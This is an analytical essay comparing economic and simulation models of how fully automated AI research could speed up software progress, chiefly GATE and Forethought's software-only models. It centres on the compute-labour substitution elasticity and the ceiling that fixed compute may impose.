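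Erdil and colleagues took GATE's elasticity of 0.61 from a 2019 review of economic studies, which put the figure for the economy as a whole between 0.45 and 0.87. According to its title, the review covers substitution between capital and labour in the United States. GATE applies the number to substitution between tasks across the world economy, which is already a stretch. A later model also assumes that it applies to AI research, where it was not measured. If 0.61 did describe substitution between experiment compute and researchers, and compute had a 30% share, AI labour could raise research effort to at most about 6 times today's level on fixed chips, but nothing in GATE supports that limit.

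A single elasticity may be too simple even for the wider economy. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin point out that GATE requires the same elasticity for every pair of tasks, including trimming hedges and driving buses. Golub worries that the elasticity stays fixed over time. AI that makes experienced workers more productive today may replace or supervise them later, and he thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions could change if ρ changed over time.

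### Simulated growth and what changes it

Potlogea and Ho report that in GATE's default simulation, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, requires automating 50–70% of tasks. The default forecast for 2027 is 23% growth, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at around one in a thousand.

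Most of this growth comes from investment. The planner's best choice for 2025 is to spend $25 trillion on AI, nearly a quarter of world output. People worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year from their work, so AI that could do all of that work would be worth paying for years in advance. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the model, estimates that investment in compute alone could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time.

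According to Epoch, the four settings that matter most are the returns to hardware research, the returns to software research, the compute needed for full automation, and the range of compute over which automation rises. Epoch says in its announcement that even with modest returns to research, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. One likely reason is that the planner can make up for slow software progress by buying more chips.

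Making tasks harder to substitute for one another has less effect than Potlogea and Ho expected. Even with values of ρ much further below zero, growth usually still accelerates sharply within the first five years. They also tested three optional settings that slow the economy down:

- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it. The tests divide the apparent value of research spending by 10.
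- Investors don't know how far automation can go. They start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it will stop at 30% of tasks.
- People whose work AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

The first setting alone barely changes AI investment in 2025. Adding the second lowers it from 24% of world output to 15%, which is still far above actual spending. With all three, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. None of these settings limits experiments. The first makes research less attractive to fund, but chips and researchers remain parts of the same budget.

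In its documentation, Epoch describes the results as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not its own predictions. It recommends using them for broad patterns rather than exact numbers, and warns that the program that searches for the planner's best choices sometimes fails to find them. The model leaves out shortages of training data and the need for robots to do physical work, which makes growth too fast. Other omissions make growth too slow, above all the absence of technological progress outside AI. Erdil and colleagues also acknowledge that a single measure of effective compute hides steps that must run in sequence, which more chips cannot shorten.

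GATE is least reliable near and after full automation, which is when a shortage of experiments would matter most. In the model, training is useful only because it lets AI do more of the tasks people do now, so the compute used for training falls to zero once AI can do all of them. A real company would presumably keep trying to build better AI and need compute to test its ideas.

Among GATE's reviewers, Benzell and Fradkin found its economic growth implausibly fast, while Greenblatt found even its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his median expectation for an AI takeoff. Both criticisms can be right, since money in the model becomes AI workers very quickly, but those workers can't directly speed up AI research.

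## Software-only models that hold hardware fixed

In GATE, AI workers can speed up AI research only by making the world richer. Two Forethought papers from 2025 instead model a direct loop: AI researchers improve AI software, and the better software gives the company more AI researchers. Both papers hold the stock of chips fixed once AI has automated all AI research. In the first, from March, Eth and Davidson ask whether software progress would then speed up or slow down. In the second, from August, Davidson and Houlden simulate how fast and how far it would go.

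If hardware is held fixed, a company can have a vast AI workforce but no more compute for experiments than before. Both papers lower their estimates to account for this, and the forecast depends heavily on how much they lower them.

### The objection that algorithms need growing compute

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For image recognition, the AI field they rely on most, their estimate is 1.4. Their central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures count only gains in efficiency. Allowing for new capabilities, and for work such as fine-tuning after a model's main training, brings r to roughly 1 to 4, which makes a software intelligence explosion look likely.

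But compute was growing quickly in the years the data cover. Perhaps researchers found better algorithms mainly because they could run more and bigger experiments every year, in which case a larger workforce with a fixed amount of hardware would find far fewer. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps only if researchers can still learn from experiments of that size when the best models are far larger. Eth and Davidson also make the much more speculative suggestion that AI researchers might abandon machine learning for systems they design explicitly, with little or no training.

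Eth and Davidson also give a reason to lower their estimate of r. While hardware was growing, researchers kept reaching scales at which nobody had yet looked for algorithms, and they could find the easy ones first. With hardware fixed, they reach no new scales, so the difficulty of finding ideas may rise faster than the historical data suggest. Eth and Davidson therefore cut r to about 0.5 to 2. The lower end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end if work on prompts and software tools can produce large gains. They give no calculation for this cut, which roughly halves r and shifts the range from mostly above 1 to both above and below 1. They still consider an explosion fairly likely.

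### The equations of the August model

Davidson and Houlden put experiment compute into the growth equation with a Cobb-Douglas function:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · (K^α · L^(1−α))^λ

Experiment compute, K, is constant, and cognitive labour, L, rises in proportion to software, A. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ(1−α)−β), and progress accelerates if λ(1−α)/β is above 1. Davidson and Houlden call this ratio r, a name also used for λ/β, but their ratio is smaller because the factor 1−α deducts compute's share of research. Calling it "deflated r" avoids confusing the two. Their median values are λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, which make λ/β equal to 2.4 and deflated r equal to 1.2. Comparing that 1.2 with the threshold of 2 that Whitfill and Wu derived for this case would count the compute shortage twice, because both numbers already account for it.

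(In the paper itself, α stands for labour's exponent instead of compute's. At 0.5 it makes no difference.)

The simulation moves forward one software doubling at a time:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

Here r means deflated r, and p = λ(1−α) is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the company doubles its parallel AI workforce, with a median of 0.3. After each doubling, the model subtracts a constant from r, chosen so that r falls to zero when software reaches its limit.

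Davidson and Houlden count gains in ability towards these doublings, as the March paper does. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months on this measure, and that it has accounted for half of all AI progress, with compute accounting for the rest. A year of overall AI progress therefore equals eight software doublings.

In these equations, experiments don't need less compute as software improves, although Eth and Davidson had used that effect as their main reply to the compute objection. If K rose in proportion to A, research effort would too, there would be no deduction, and the median r would be 2.4.

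### The initial speed-up

Full automation could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden define it as replacing each researcher with 30 AI copies that are as capable as the original and think 30 times as fast, which raises cognitive labour 900-fold. The first uncertain input is how much this speeds up software progress. Constant compute matters here already, because 900 times as much cognitive labour has to share the same compute for experiments.

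The definition comes from an interview study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine waking up to such a workforce. Most said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said experiments were already queuing for compute. Another listed many things worth improving, from the choice of training data to the numerical precision of the calculations, and said testing each one would still require compute.

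The interviewed researchers disagreed about how much more they could learn from the same compute by choosing experiments better. Some thought that competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could. One thought that experiments vary enormously in value and that an AI workforce might run many more of the best ones. Small experiments would benefit most, because writing the code usually takes longer than running them. But small experiments can be misleading about larger models. One researcher said that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Fine-tuning needs little compute, and one interviewee said it was limited by a shortage of talent instead.

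| Researcher | How fast overall progress would go | Speed-up of experimental work from having no bugs | Speed-up of experimental work from using smaller scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' in 1.5 | 1.5–2 times | More than from having no bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' in 3 | 2–5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years' in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster |
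| 5 | 3 years' in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 5% | 15–20% |

The answers range from 1.5 to 20 times today's pace. They also differ on whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected progress to be ten times as fast at first but only about three times as fast over the longer period, whereas researchers 1 and 5 expected the pace to keep rising. This is close to a disagreement about whether deflated r is above or below 1, except that the interviewers told everyone to assume that compute would keep growing at its recent rate. The interviewers also told them to assume that the AI copies had their own chips, so running the copies would not reduce the compute available for experiments.

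Davidson and Houlden use the geometric mean of these overall estimates, which is 5 times. They double it to 10 times for software alone, because software accounts for half of progress. When the interviewees judged each source of improvement separately, the average was higher, at 14 times overall or 28 times for software.

The Cobb-Douglas function gives another estimate. Thirty times as many researchers working in parallel raise the pace by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, where the 0.6 accounts for duplicated work. Thirty times faster thinking involves no duplication, so it raises the pace by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. The combined speed-up is about 15 times. The exponent of 0.5 represents the whole effect of scarce compute, and without it the two factors would be 7.7 and 30, for a speed-up of about 230 times. A compute share of 0.7 would lower the exponent to 0.3 and the speed-up to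 about 5 times.

AI 2027's survey of researchers leads to a 21-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will have made some of the easy improvements before full automation arrives. Their choice looks sensible. Most of their estimates ultimately come from researchers imagining a situation that nobody has been in.

### Adjusting r for frozen hardware

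The second input is deflated r, which decides whether progress accelerates after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden start from the same figure for image recognition as the March paper and adjust it in five steps:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency compared with growth in researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
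| Fine-tuning, prompting and software tools add further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new hardware scales to explore (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find before full automation (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

Holding hardware constant accounts for the drop in r from 4 to 1.7, which is slightly more than the halving in March. Without the two steps that make up this drop, and if the last step reduced r by the same proportion, r would end up near 2.8. Progress would then accelerate over most of the distance to the limits of software.

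The ratio of 9/16 comes from two measurements of how quickly training efficiency improved in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden treat the difference as the benefit of growing hardware, though they note that OpenAI's method does not hold hardware exactly constant either.

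The cut in r from 4 to 3 is harder to defend. In the paper's equation, with α at one half, compute contributes as much as labour when both grow at the same rate. If experiment compute had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, freezing it would halve r, and the cut would be larger if compute had grown faster. Halving r at this step and keeping the later steps in proportion gives a final value of about 0.8, which means progress would slow from the first doubling.

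Their reason for a smaller cut is that near-frontier experiments are the most valuable, and growing compute never gave researchers many more of them. If so, past progress already happened with a roughly fixed supply of experiments. The argument is reasonable, but whether the median case accelerates then depends on a judgment about which experiments matter.

Davidson and Houlden give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for error by a factor of three in either direction, and they estimate about a 60% chance that r starts above 1.

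### The distance to the limits of software

Software on fixed hardware must stop improving at some point, since no program could make a pocket calculator match a human expert. The third input is how far away that limit is when AI automates research. Davidson and Houlden estimate this distance in two parts, both measured in orders of magnitude of training efficiency.

A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years of learning. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP, AI learning is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. The paper widens this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

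The remaining improvements would take AI beyond human learning. Brains may have far too little data for their size, and correcting this could yield a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better teaching material might multiply that gain by 3 to 300, escaping the brain's physical constraints by 3 to 100, and better basic learning algorithms by 3 to 30. With a few smaller items, the total is 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden find the top figure extremely high and suspect some double counting, so they cut it to 10.

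The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. The limit assumes fixed hardware, because it concerns how far AI could improve with the same training compute. The estimate does not account for the number of experiments needed to find all these improvements, and in the simulation, experiment compute never becomes scarcer, however large the AI workforce grows.

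### Two trajectories

At the median speed-up of 8, the first software doubling takes three months divided by 8, or 11.4 days. Suppose p is 0.3 and the limit is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings.

If deflated r starts at 1.2, the exponent in the doubling formula is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05. The second doubling takes 2^(−0.05) = 0.966 times as long as the first, or 11.0 days. Deflated r then falls by 1.2/88, to 1.186, and the calculation repeats. If r starts at 0.7, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/0.7 − 1) = 0.129, and the second doubling takes 9% longer than the first.

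| Doubling | Length if r starts at 1.2 | Length if r starts at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| 2nd | 11.0 days | 12.5 days |
| 5th | 10.1 days | 16.6 days |
| 10th | 9.0 days | 29 days |
| 14th | 8.6 days | 49 days |
| 20th | 8.7 days | Not in the first year |
| 30th | 11.7 days | Not in the first year |
| 35th | 15.7 days | Not in the first year |

In the first case, software doubles about 35 times in a year, equivalent to 4.4 years of overall AI progress. The acceleration is mild and ends early, because deflated r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 once software has covered one sixth of the distance to its limit (1 − 1/r, using the starting value of r). Most of the year's gain comes from the initial jump in speed, and r matters mainly because it is high enough to keep the added speed from fading quickly.

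In the second case, progress slows from the start, but software still doubles 14 times, equivalent to 1.8 years of progress. In the March paper's example with the same r, each doubling took 35% longer than the one before. That example left out the losses from parallel work, which make both acceleration and deceleration more gradual in the August model.

The first trajectory also depends heavily on the Cobb-Douglas assumption. After 35 doublings, cognitive labour has grown about 34-billion-fold while experiment compute has not changed. Research effort rises by the square root of that growth, roughly 185,000-fold. With the same compute share and a ρ of −0.4, it would have risen less than sixfold, however much cognitive labour grew. Davidson had argued against such low ceilings in his April 2025 note on compute bottlenecks, and the August simulation has no ceiling of this kind.

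### The forecast and its sensitivity

Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times with random draws from their ranges. They find a 57% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress in one year or less, and a 41% chance that it does so within four months. For at least ten years of progress, the chances are 18% and 12%. They round the one-year figures to about 60% and 20%, and tell readers not to trust the exact numbers.

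AI took roughly three years to progress from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to OpenAI's o3. Here, three years' worth of progress would start from AI that already matches human AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast. They rule out progress thirty times as fast unless AI finds a fundamentally new approach. Growth in compute would add to all these figures.

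Changing one input at a time in their formula, with the others at their medians, gives the following amounts of overall AI progress in the first year:

| Input | Low value | Median | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8, 32) | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |
| Deflated r (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 1.0 year | 4.4 years | 10.9 years |
| Years of progress to the limit (6, 11, 16) | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
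| p (0.15, 0.3, 0.6) | 4.3 years | 4.4 years | 4.5 years |

Deflated r has the largest effect. The distance to the limit matters much less in the median case, because progress slows long before software reaches the limit. The distance becomes decisive when r is high, because software can make ten years of progress in one year only if the limit is more than ten years of progress away.

The random draws treat these inputs as independent. Davidson and Houlden defend this for p and r because r can be estimated directly from past data, so a high p should only raise the estimate of β. But the compute share affects p, r and the initial speed-up, always in the same direction. If experiments matter more than expected, the initial speed-up is smaller and progress also fades faster.

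The compute share has a large effect on progress in the first year. With λ and β at their medians, the limit 11 years away and the speed-up taken from the Cobb-Douglas formula, a share of 0.5 gives 5.8 years of progress. A share of 0.3 gives a speed-up of 45, a deflated r of 1.7 and about 9 years of progress. A share of 0.7 gives a speed-up of 5, a deflated r of 0.7 and only 1.7 years of progress. Drawing the speed-up and r separately mixes pessimistic speed-ups with optimistic values of r, which probably understates the probability of both very fast and very slow outcomes.

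### Disputes about the inputs

The estimated distance to the limit in Davidson and Houlden's paper has drawn the sharpest criticism. Readers asked why better learning algorithms should be worth 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, and worried that the paper's mathematics would make guesses look like evidence. In the online discussion, Davidson said he had asked various people which improvements were possible and how big they might be, then had others review the answers. He agreed that the range should be much wider, with more probability on really dramatic explosions. But he didn't consider this a flaw in the model, because he thought the uncertainty was real and a simulation should reflect it. If the range should be wider in this way and the rest of the model is right, the 18% chance of ten years' progress looks too low.

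The evidence on r is poor too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents very uncertain estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1. It also identifies serious problems in the data on research inputs and outputs. Davidson and Houlden already acknowledge much of this by including a threefold margin on each side.

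They also acknowledge that their main simulation exaggerates the explosion because it ignores the effects of AI before full automation. If AI speeds up research thirtyfold at full automation, weaker AI may already have sped it up tenfold and used up many of the easy improvements. In an alternative version, AI's contribution builds up over five years, starting with an extra 10% on the usual rate of software progress. In that version, three years of progress in one year is still likely, and ten years of progress in one year is still unlikely.

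Time is a separate constraint from compute. Ord argues that models of this kind make runaway growth look easier than it is because they leave out how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Growth can approach infinity only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and accelerating progress would probably end when the cycle could get no shorter. The limit on software already prevents infinite growth in the August model, but the point about minimum cycle time still applies. At the top of the range for r, the formula gives a software doubling time of well under a day.

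Eth and Davidson had answered a version of this in March. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can use a factor of 3 to shorten its training runs and the remaining factor of 10 to improve its models. Davidson and Houlden apply the same idea in another version of their simulation, where training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five software doublings, it now takes six, because one goes toward faster training. This changes none of the four probabilities by more than two percentage points.

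This accounts for the time needed to train each new generation of AI, provided that runs can keep getting shorter. It does not separately account for experiments that must run one after another, which could slow progress even in the median case, where software doubles about every nine days at its fastest.

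## Whether fixed compute caps the speed of research

The August 2025 simulation has no ceiling on research effort because Davidson and Houlden set ρ to exactly 0. Four months earlier, in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson had written that this value was probably a bit too high. If ρ is even slightly below 0, there is a ceiling. Two researchers at Epoch AI think it is probably low enough to stop a software intelligence explosion almost immediately, while Davidson thinks it is probably high enough not to affect the early stages. Ryan Greenblatt, one of GATE's reviewers, doubts the formula that produces the ceiling.

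### Where the ceiling comes from

If experiment compute stays at today's level, K is 1 and the CES function becomes

F = [α + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, a thousand times the labour brings it down to 0.25, and ten billion times the labour brings it down to 0.01. With unlimited labour the term disappears, which leaves

F = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so no workforce, however large, could raise research effort above 32 times today's level.

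| ρ | σ | Ceiling if α = 0.3 | Ceiling if α = 0.5 | Ceiling if α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 20 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 411 | 32 | 7.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 169,000 | 1,024 | 55 |

The compute share, α, matters as much as ρ, though Davidson treats it as less important and uses α = 0.5 throughout his note. At ρ = −0.2, a compute share of 0.3, Davidson's 2023 figure for research in general, gives a ceiling of about 411. A share of 0.67, the estimate for AI companies in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives a ceiling of about 7. With α = 0.5, ρ would have to fall from about −0.12 to −0.35 to lower the ceiling by the same amount.

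Researchers' guesses suggest an even smaller share. According to Davidson and Houlden, the researchers interviewed for AI 2027 expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If ρ is −0.4, that answer implies an α of about 0.15 and a ceiling of about 115, 20 times the ceiling for α = 0.5.

Davidson's note treats research effort and the speed of software progress as the same thing. But in the growth equation, speed depends on F^λ, where F is research effort. With the August model's λ of 0.6, a 32-fold ceiling on effort implies an 8-fold ceiling on speed.

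Progress can stop accelerating long before research effort gets near the ceiling. Acceleration depends on the labour share, the percentage by which 1% more labour raises research effort:

labour share = (1 − α) · L^ρ ÷ [α + (1 − α) · L^ρ]

The labour share is 1 − α at today's mix of inputs. It stays at that value under Cobb-Douglas, but if ρ is negative, it falls towards zero as labour becomes abundant. Software progress accelerates only while λ/β times the labour share is above 1.

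### The estimate from manufacturing

The best-known argument for a low ceiling appeared shortly before Davidson's note, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue mainly that AI will create more economic value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. To make that case, they had to address the possibility that AI research is a special case because AI can improve itself.

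Erdil and Barnett think a self-sustaining software loop would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But they think research also needs data from experiments. Among the areas of software they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, though they admit they can't tell from it how well thinking could replace experiments.

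Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for AI research, so they look at the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complements. For example, they cite a 2014 estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval. Erdil and Barnett write that if the inputs to AI research were this complementary, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

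Erdil and Barnett show no calculation for the last step, and Davidson couldn't work out where their figure came from. He tried to reconstruct it from the maximum speed, which is about six times today's at ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5. The figure can also be reached from the labour share. A σ of 0.7 is a ρ of −0.43. If labour starts at today's level and grows tenfold, the labour share falls from 0.5 to 0.27, and progress is still accelerating only if λ/β is above about 3.7, compared with Davidson and Houlden's median of 2.4. So if "fizzle out" means that progress stops accelerating, the claim follows from the borrowed elasticity for most plausible returns to research.

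The weak step is using an elasticity from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval studied how factories combine workers with machines, so applying their number to AI research means treating experiments like machines and discovery like production. Whitfill and Wu also doubt that it applies, which is the reason they gave in *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* for collecting data on AI companies. Estimates from other industries vary too much to determine the value anyway. The economic estimates that Davidson had heard of put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, and at α = 0.5 the ceiling rises from about 2 to about 100 across that range.

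Erdil and Barnett also cite as evidence that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries and later with AI coding tools, yet science has not sped up dramatically. This suggests that the tasks within research are complements, but they acknowledge that it is only weak evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. They call all this evidence low in quality and don't rule out a σ of 1 or more. They conclude that people should treat a software explosion as unlikely by default.

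### Davidson's case for a higher value

Davidson replied with many reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, which would mean that the supply of experiments isn't fixed even if compute is. In the others, Davidson accepts a fixed supply and disputes how much it matters.

#### Long-run estimates

Most studies of ρ measure how production responds over a short period. Over longer periods, estimates tend to be closer to 0, and Cobb-Douglas describes long-run economic growth well. Davidson cites Charles Jones's 2003 explanation that a company can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers with its existing equipment, but people eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. This takes years for human workers, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise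 their own work in days or weeks.

This is a good reason to take values near 0 seriously. However, economies that grew for decades kept adding capital, whereas a software explosion has to happen with a fixed amount of compute. The AI researchers would also have to find out which new research methods work, and they would need experiments to test some of them.

Jones's more recent work puts more weight on bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti find that automation makes economic growth accelerate remarkably slowly, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another and the work people still do, which improves slowly, holds back total output. Their result therefore applies more to the years before full automation than to a company whose AI does everything and lacks only chips.

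Davidson also describes an extreme case, which he tentatively credits to Greenblatt, in which infinitely many AI researchers replace experiments by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would in principle remove any cap on the speed of research. But AI researchers run on chips too, and working through the arithmetic would take far more computation than running the experiment. A company with too many AI researchers would do better to switch some off and use their chips for experiments, but if it divided its compute as AI 2027 assumes, switching off all of them would raise experiment compute by less than a third.

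#### Extrapolation

In the studies behind these estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. With α = 0.5 and fixed compute, the CES function gives these multiples of today's research effort:

| Cognitive labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
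| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |

The columns are hard to tell apart after a doubling of the workforce, but at 100,000 times the labour, the first is 57 times the last. Economists can estimate ρ better by studying how companies respond to changing prices, but nobody has tested whether a single ρ holds over so large a range. Davidson also notes that economists favour the CES function more for its convenient mathematics than for its fit to data. He is right that this undermines the ceiling of 6, but it undermines Cobb-Douglas just as much, since the first column extrapolates as far as the others.

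#### Smarter and faster workers

The manufacturing estimates measure the effect of having more workers. Automated researchers would also become smarter and think faster, and Davidson expects compute to limit those gains less. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. At ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, even an infinite workforce couldn't speed up progress that much, so if the survey's estimate is right, at least one of those values is wrong.

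In the formula, though, making the workforce smarter only increases L, which doesn't raise the ceiling because the ceiling already assumes that L is infinite. Ability raises the ceiling only if it also makes compute more productive. If better researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, the effect is the same as doubling K, so the ceiling doubles. The researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 disagreed on this point.

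Data from AI companies would not easily resolve this question. In the discussion of Whitfill and Wu's post, one reader pointed out that companies can hire more people but can't buy much extra speed or ability, so their past choices provide little evidence about either. Whitfill and Wu agreed that they had treated all labour as identical.

#### Implausibly low ceilings

Davidson argues that the ceilings themselves are hard to believe, and he treats this as one of his more important reasons. If trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today, he thinks it implausible that software progress would speed up less than 10-fold, and somewhat implausible that it would speed up less than 30-fold. They could optimise every part of the software and get more out of each experiment. The managers of a washing-machine factory have much less to gain from optimising everything, and they have no comparable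 way to test ideas, as AI researchers can on small models.

This is a judgment about the ceiling, and converting it to a value of ρ requires a value of α. If α = 0.5, a ceiling of at least 30 means ρ is above about −0.2. The lower bound on ρ is −0.12 if α = 0.67 and −0.35 if α = 0.3.

The argument is also close to circular, because people who doubt an explosion are likely to doubt a 30-fold speed-up as well. Davidson grants that a sceptic could defend a low maximum speed-up. The 2024 interviews give this position some support. The interviewees' average answer was a tenfold speed-up of software progress, which the formula gives at ρ = −0.2, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range, if no work is duplicated. The interviewees were also assuming that compute would keep growing.

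#### Several routes to progress

When ρ is negative, the scarcest input limits the speed of research. Davidson's last argument is that AI companies have several ways to make progress and need only one that works. They might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better software tools around existing models, or use each model to produce training data for the next. Each route could have its own ρ, and a company with abundant AI labour would choose the route where that labour helps most, so compute would stop an explosion only if it limited every route.

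I think this would be Davidson's best argument if any one route could produce enough progress on its own, but it is uncertain whether one could. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that fine-tuning, prompting and software tools may bring sharply diminishing gains unless the underlying model also improves.

### Davidson's range and his odds

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within this range, he expects compute to make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He seems to underestimate how soon compute matters, because when labour has grown 1,000-fold, research effort is already three times as high at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

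The difference is larger in a feedback loop. In the August model, full automation multiplies cognitive labour by 900. At ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5, this cuts the labour share from 0.5 to 0.2. The labour share times the median λ/β of 2.4 is then 0.49 instead of 1.2, so progress slows from the first doubling. Even if the initial speed-up is still eightfold, software contributes less than two years' worth of overall AI progress in the first year, compared with 4.4 in the published median case. Progress accelerates at these medians only if ρ is above about −0.05, which excludes three quarters of the range Davidson considered most likely in April.

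Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%. For this estimate, he defined an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, with no additional hardware. If software efficiency normally doubles every six months, that increase would take more than eight years at the normal pace, so research would have to go more than eight times as fast on average. At ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, such a speedup is impossible, even if ideas never get harder to find.

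He called these numbers very tentative and wasn't sure that he and Epoch disagreed about the outcome. The difference was clearer by August, when Davidson and Houlden expected a software explosion to last for at least several orders of magnitude and contrasted this with Erdil and Barnett's limit of one order of magnitude. Five orders of magnitude is about five years of overall AI progress at recent rates. The August simulation gave a 57% chance of three years' progress and an 18% chance of ten, roughly in line with the April estimate.

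Even if fixed compute capped progress at five times today's speed, that pace would be disruptive. Greenblatt has stressed that automating AI research would speed up progress even without an explosion, and Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates by how much, assuming compute keeps growing.

### Whether today's inputs are balanced

Setting α to 0.5 means assuming that 1% more compute and 1% more labour would help equally today. In the online discussion of Davidson's note, Greenblatt objected that the ceiling depends on this assumption. He imagined a company with today's chips and a single researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Applied to Bob's company with ρ at −0.4, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about fourfold, but real AI companies, staffed by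 ordinary people, are obviously far more than four times as fast as Bob.

Greenblatt made the same argument about compute, using the example of a company with today's staff whose only source of compute is a man with an abacus. That company could use the formula to conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

Davidson replied that nobody in those companies would have reason to set α at one half. Bob can't use the chips he already has, so his employer would pay almost nothing for more. Real companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and their researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that neither input is close to useless now.

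The arithmetic supports Davidson. Suppose a real company has 1,000 researchers, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4. Bob then supplies one ten-thousandth of its labour. Under the formula, the real company is about 1,900 times as fast as Bob, and a company with unlimited labour is about 10,600 times as fast as Bob. The compute share at Bob's company is about 2%. The absurd result comes from giving Bob a compute share of 50%, so the thought experiment shows how much the ceiling depends on measuring α correctly but doesn't refute the CES function.

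Greenblatt's argument from history is harder to answer. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared, while the number of researchers had grown by three or four. If the inputs are balanced today and ρ is −0.4, compute's share in 2012 must have been at least 97%. Doubling the number of researchers would then have raised research effort by less than 2%, which is very hard to believe. Complementarity also implies that companies would have spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, which Greenblatt thought was clearly false.

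Davidson found the historical argument compelling, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he thought it was weaker if researchers specifically need near-frontier experiments, because the supply of those has changed far less than the supply of compute.

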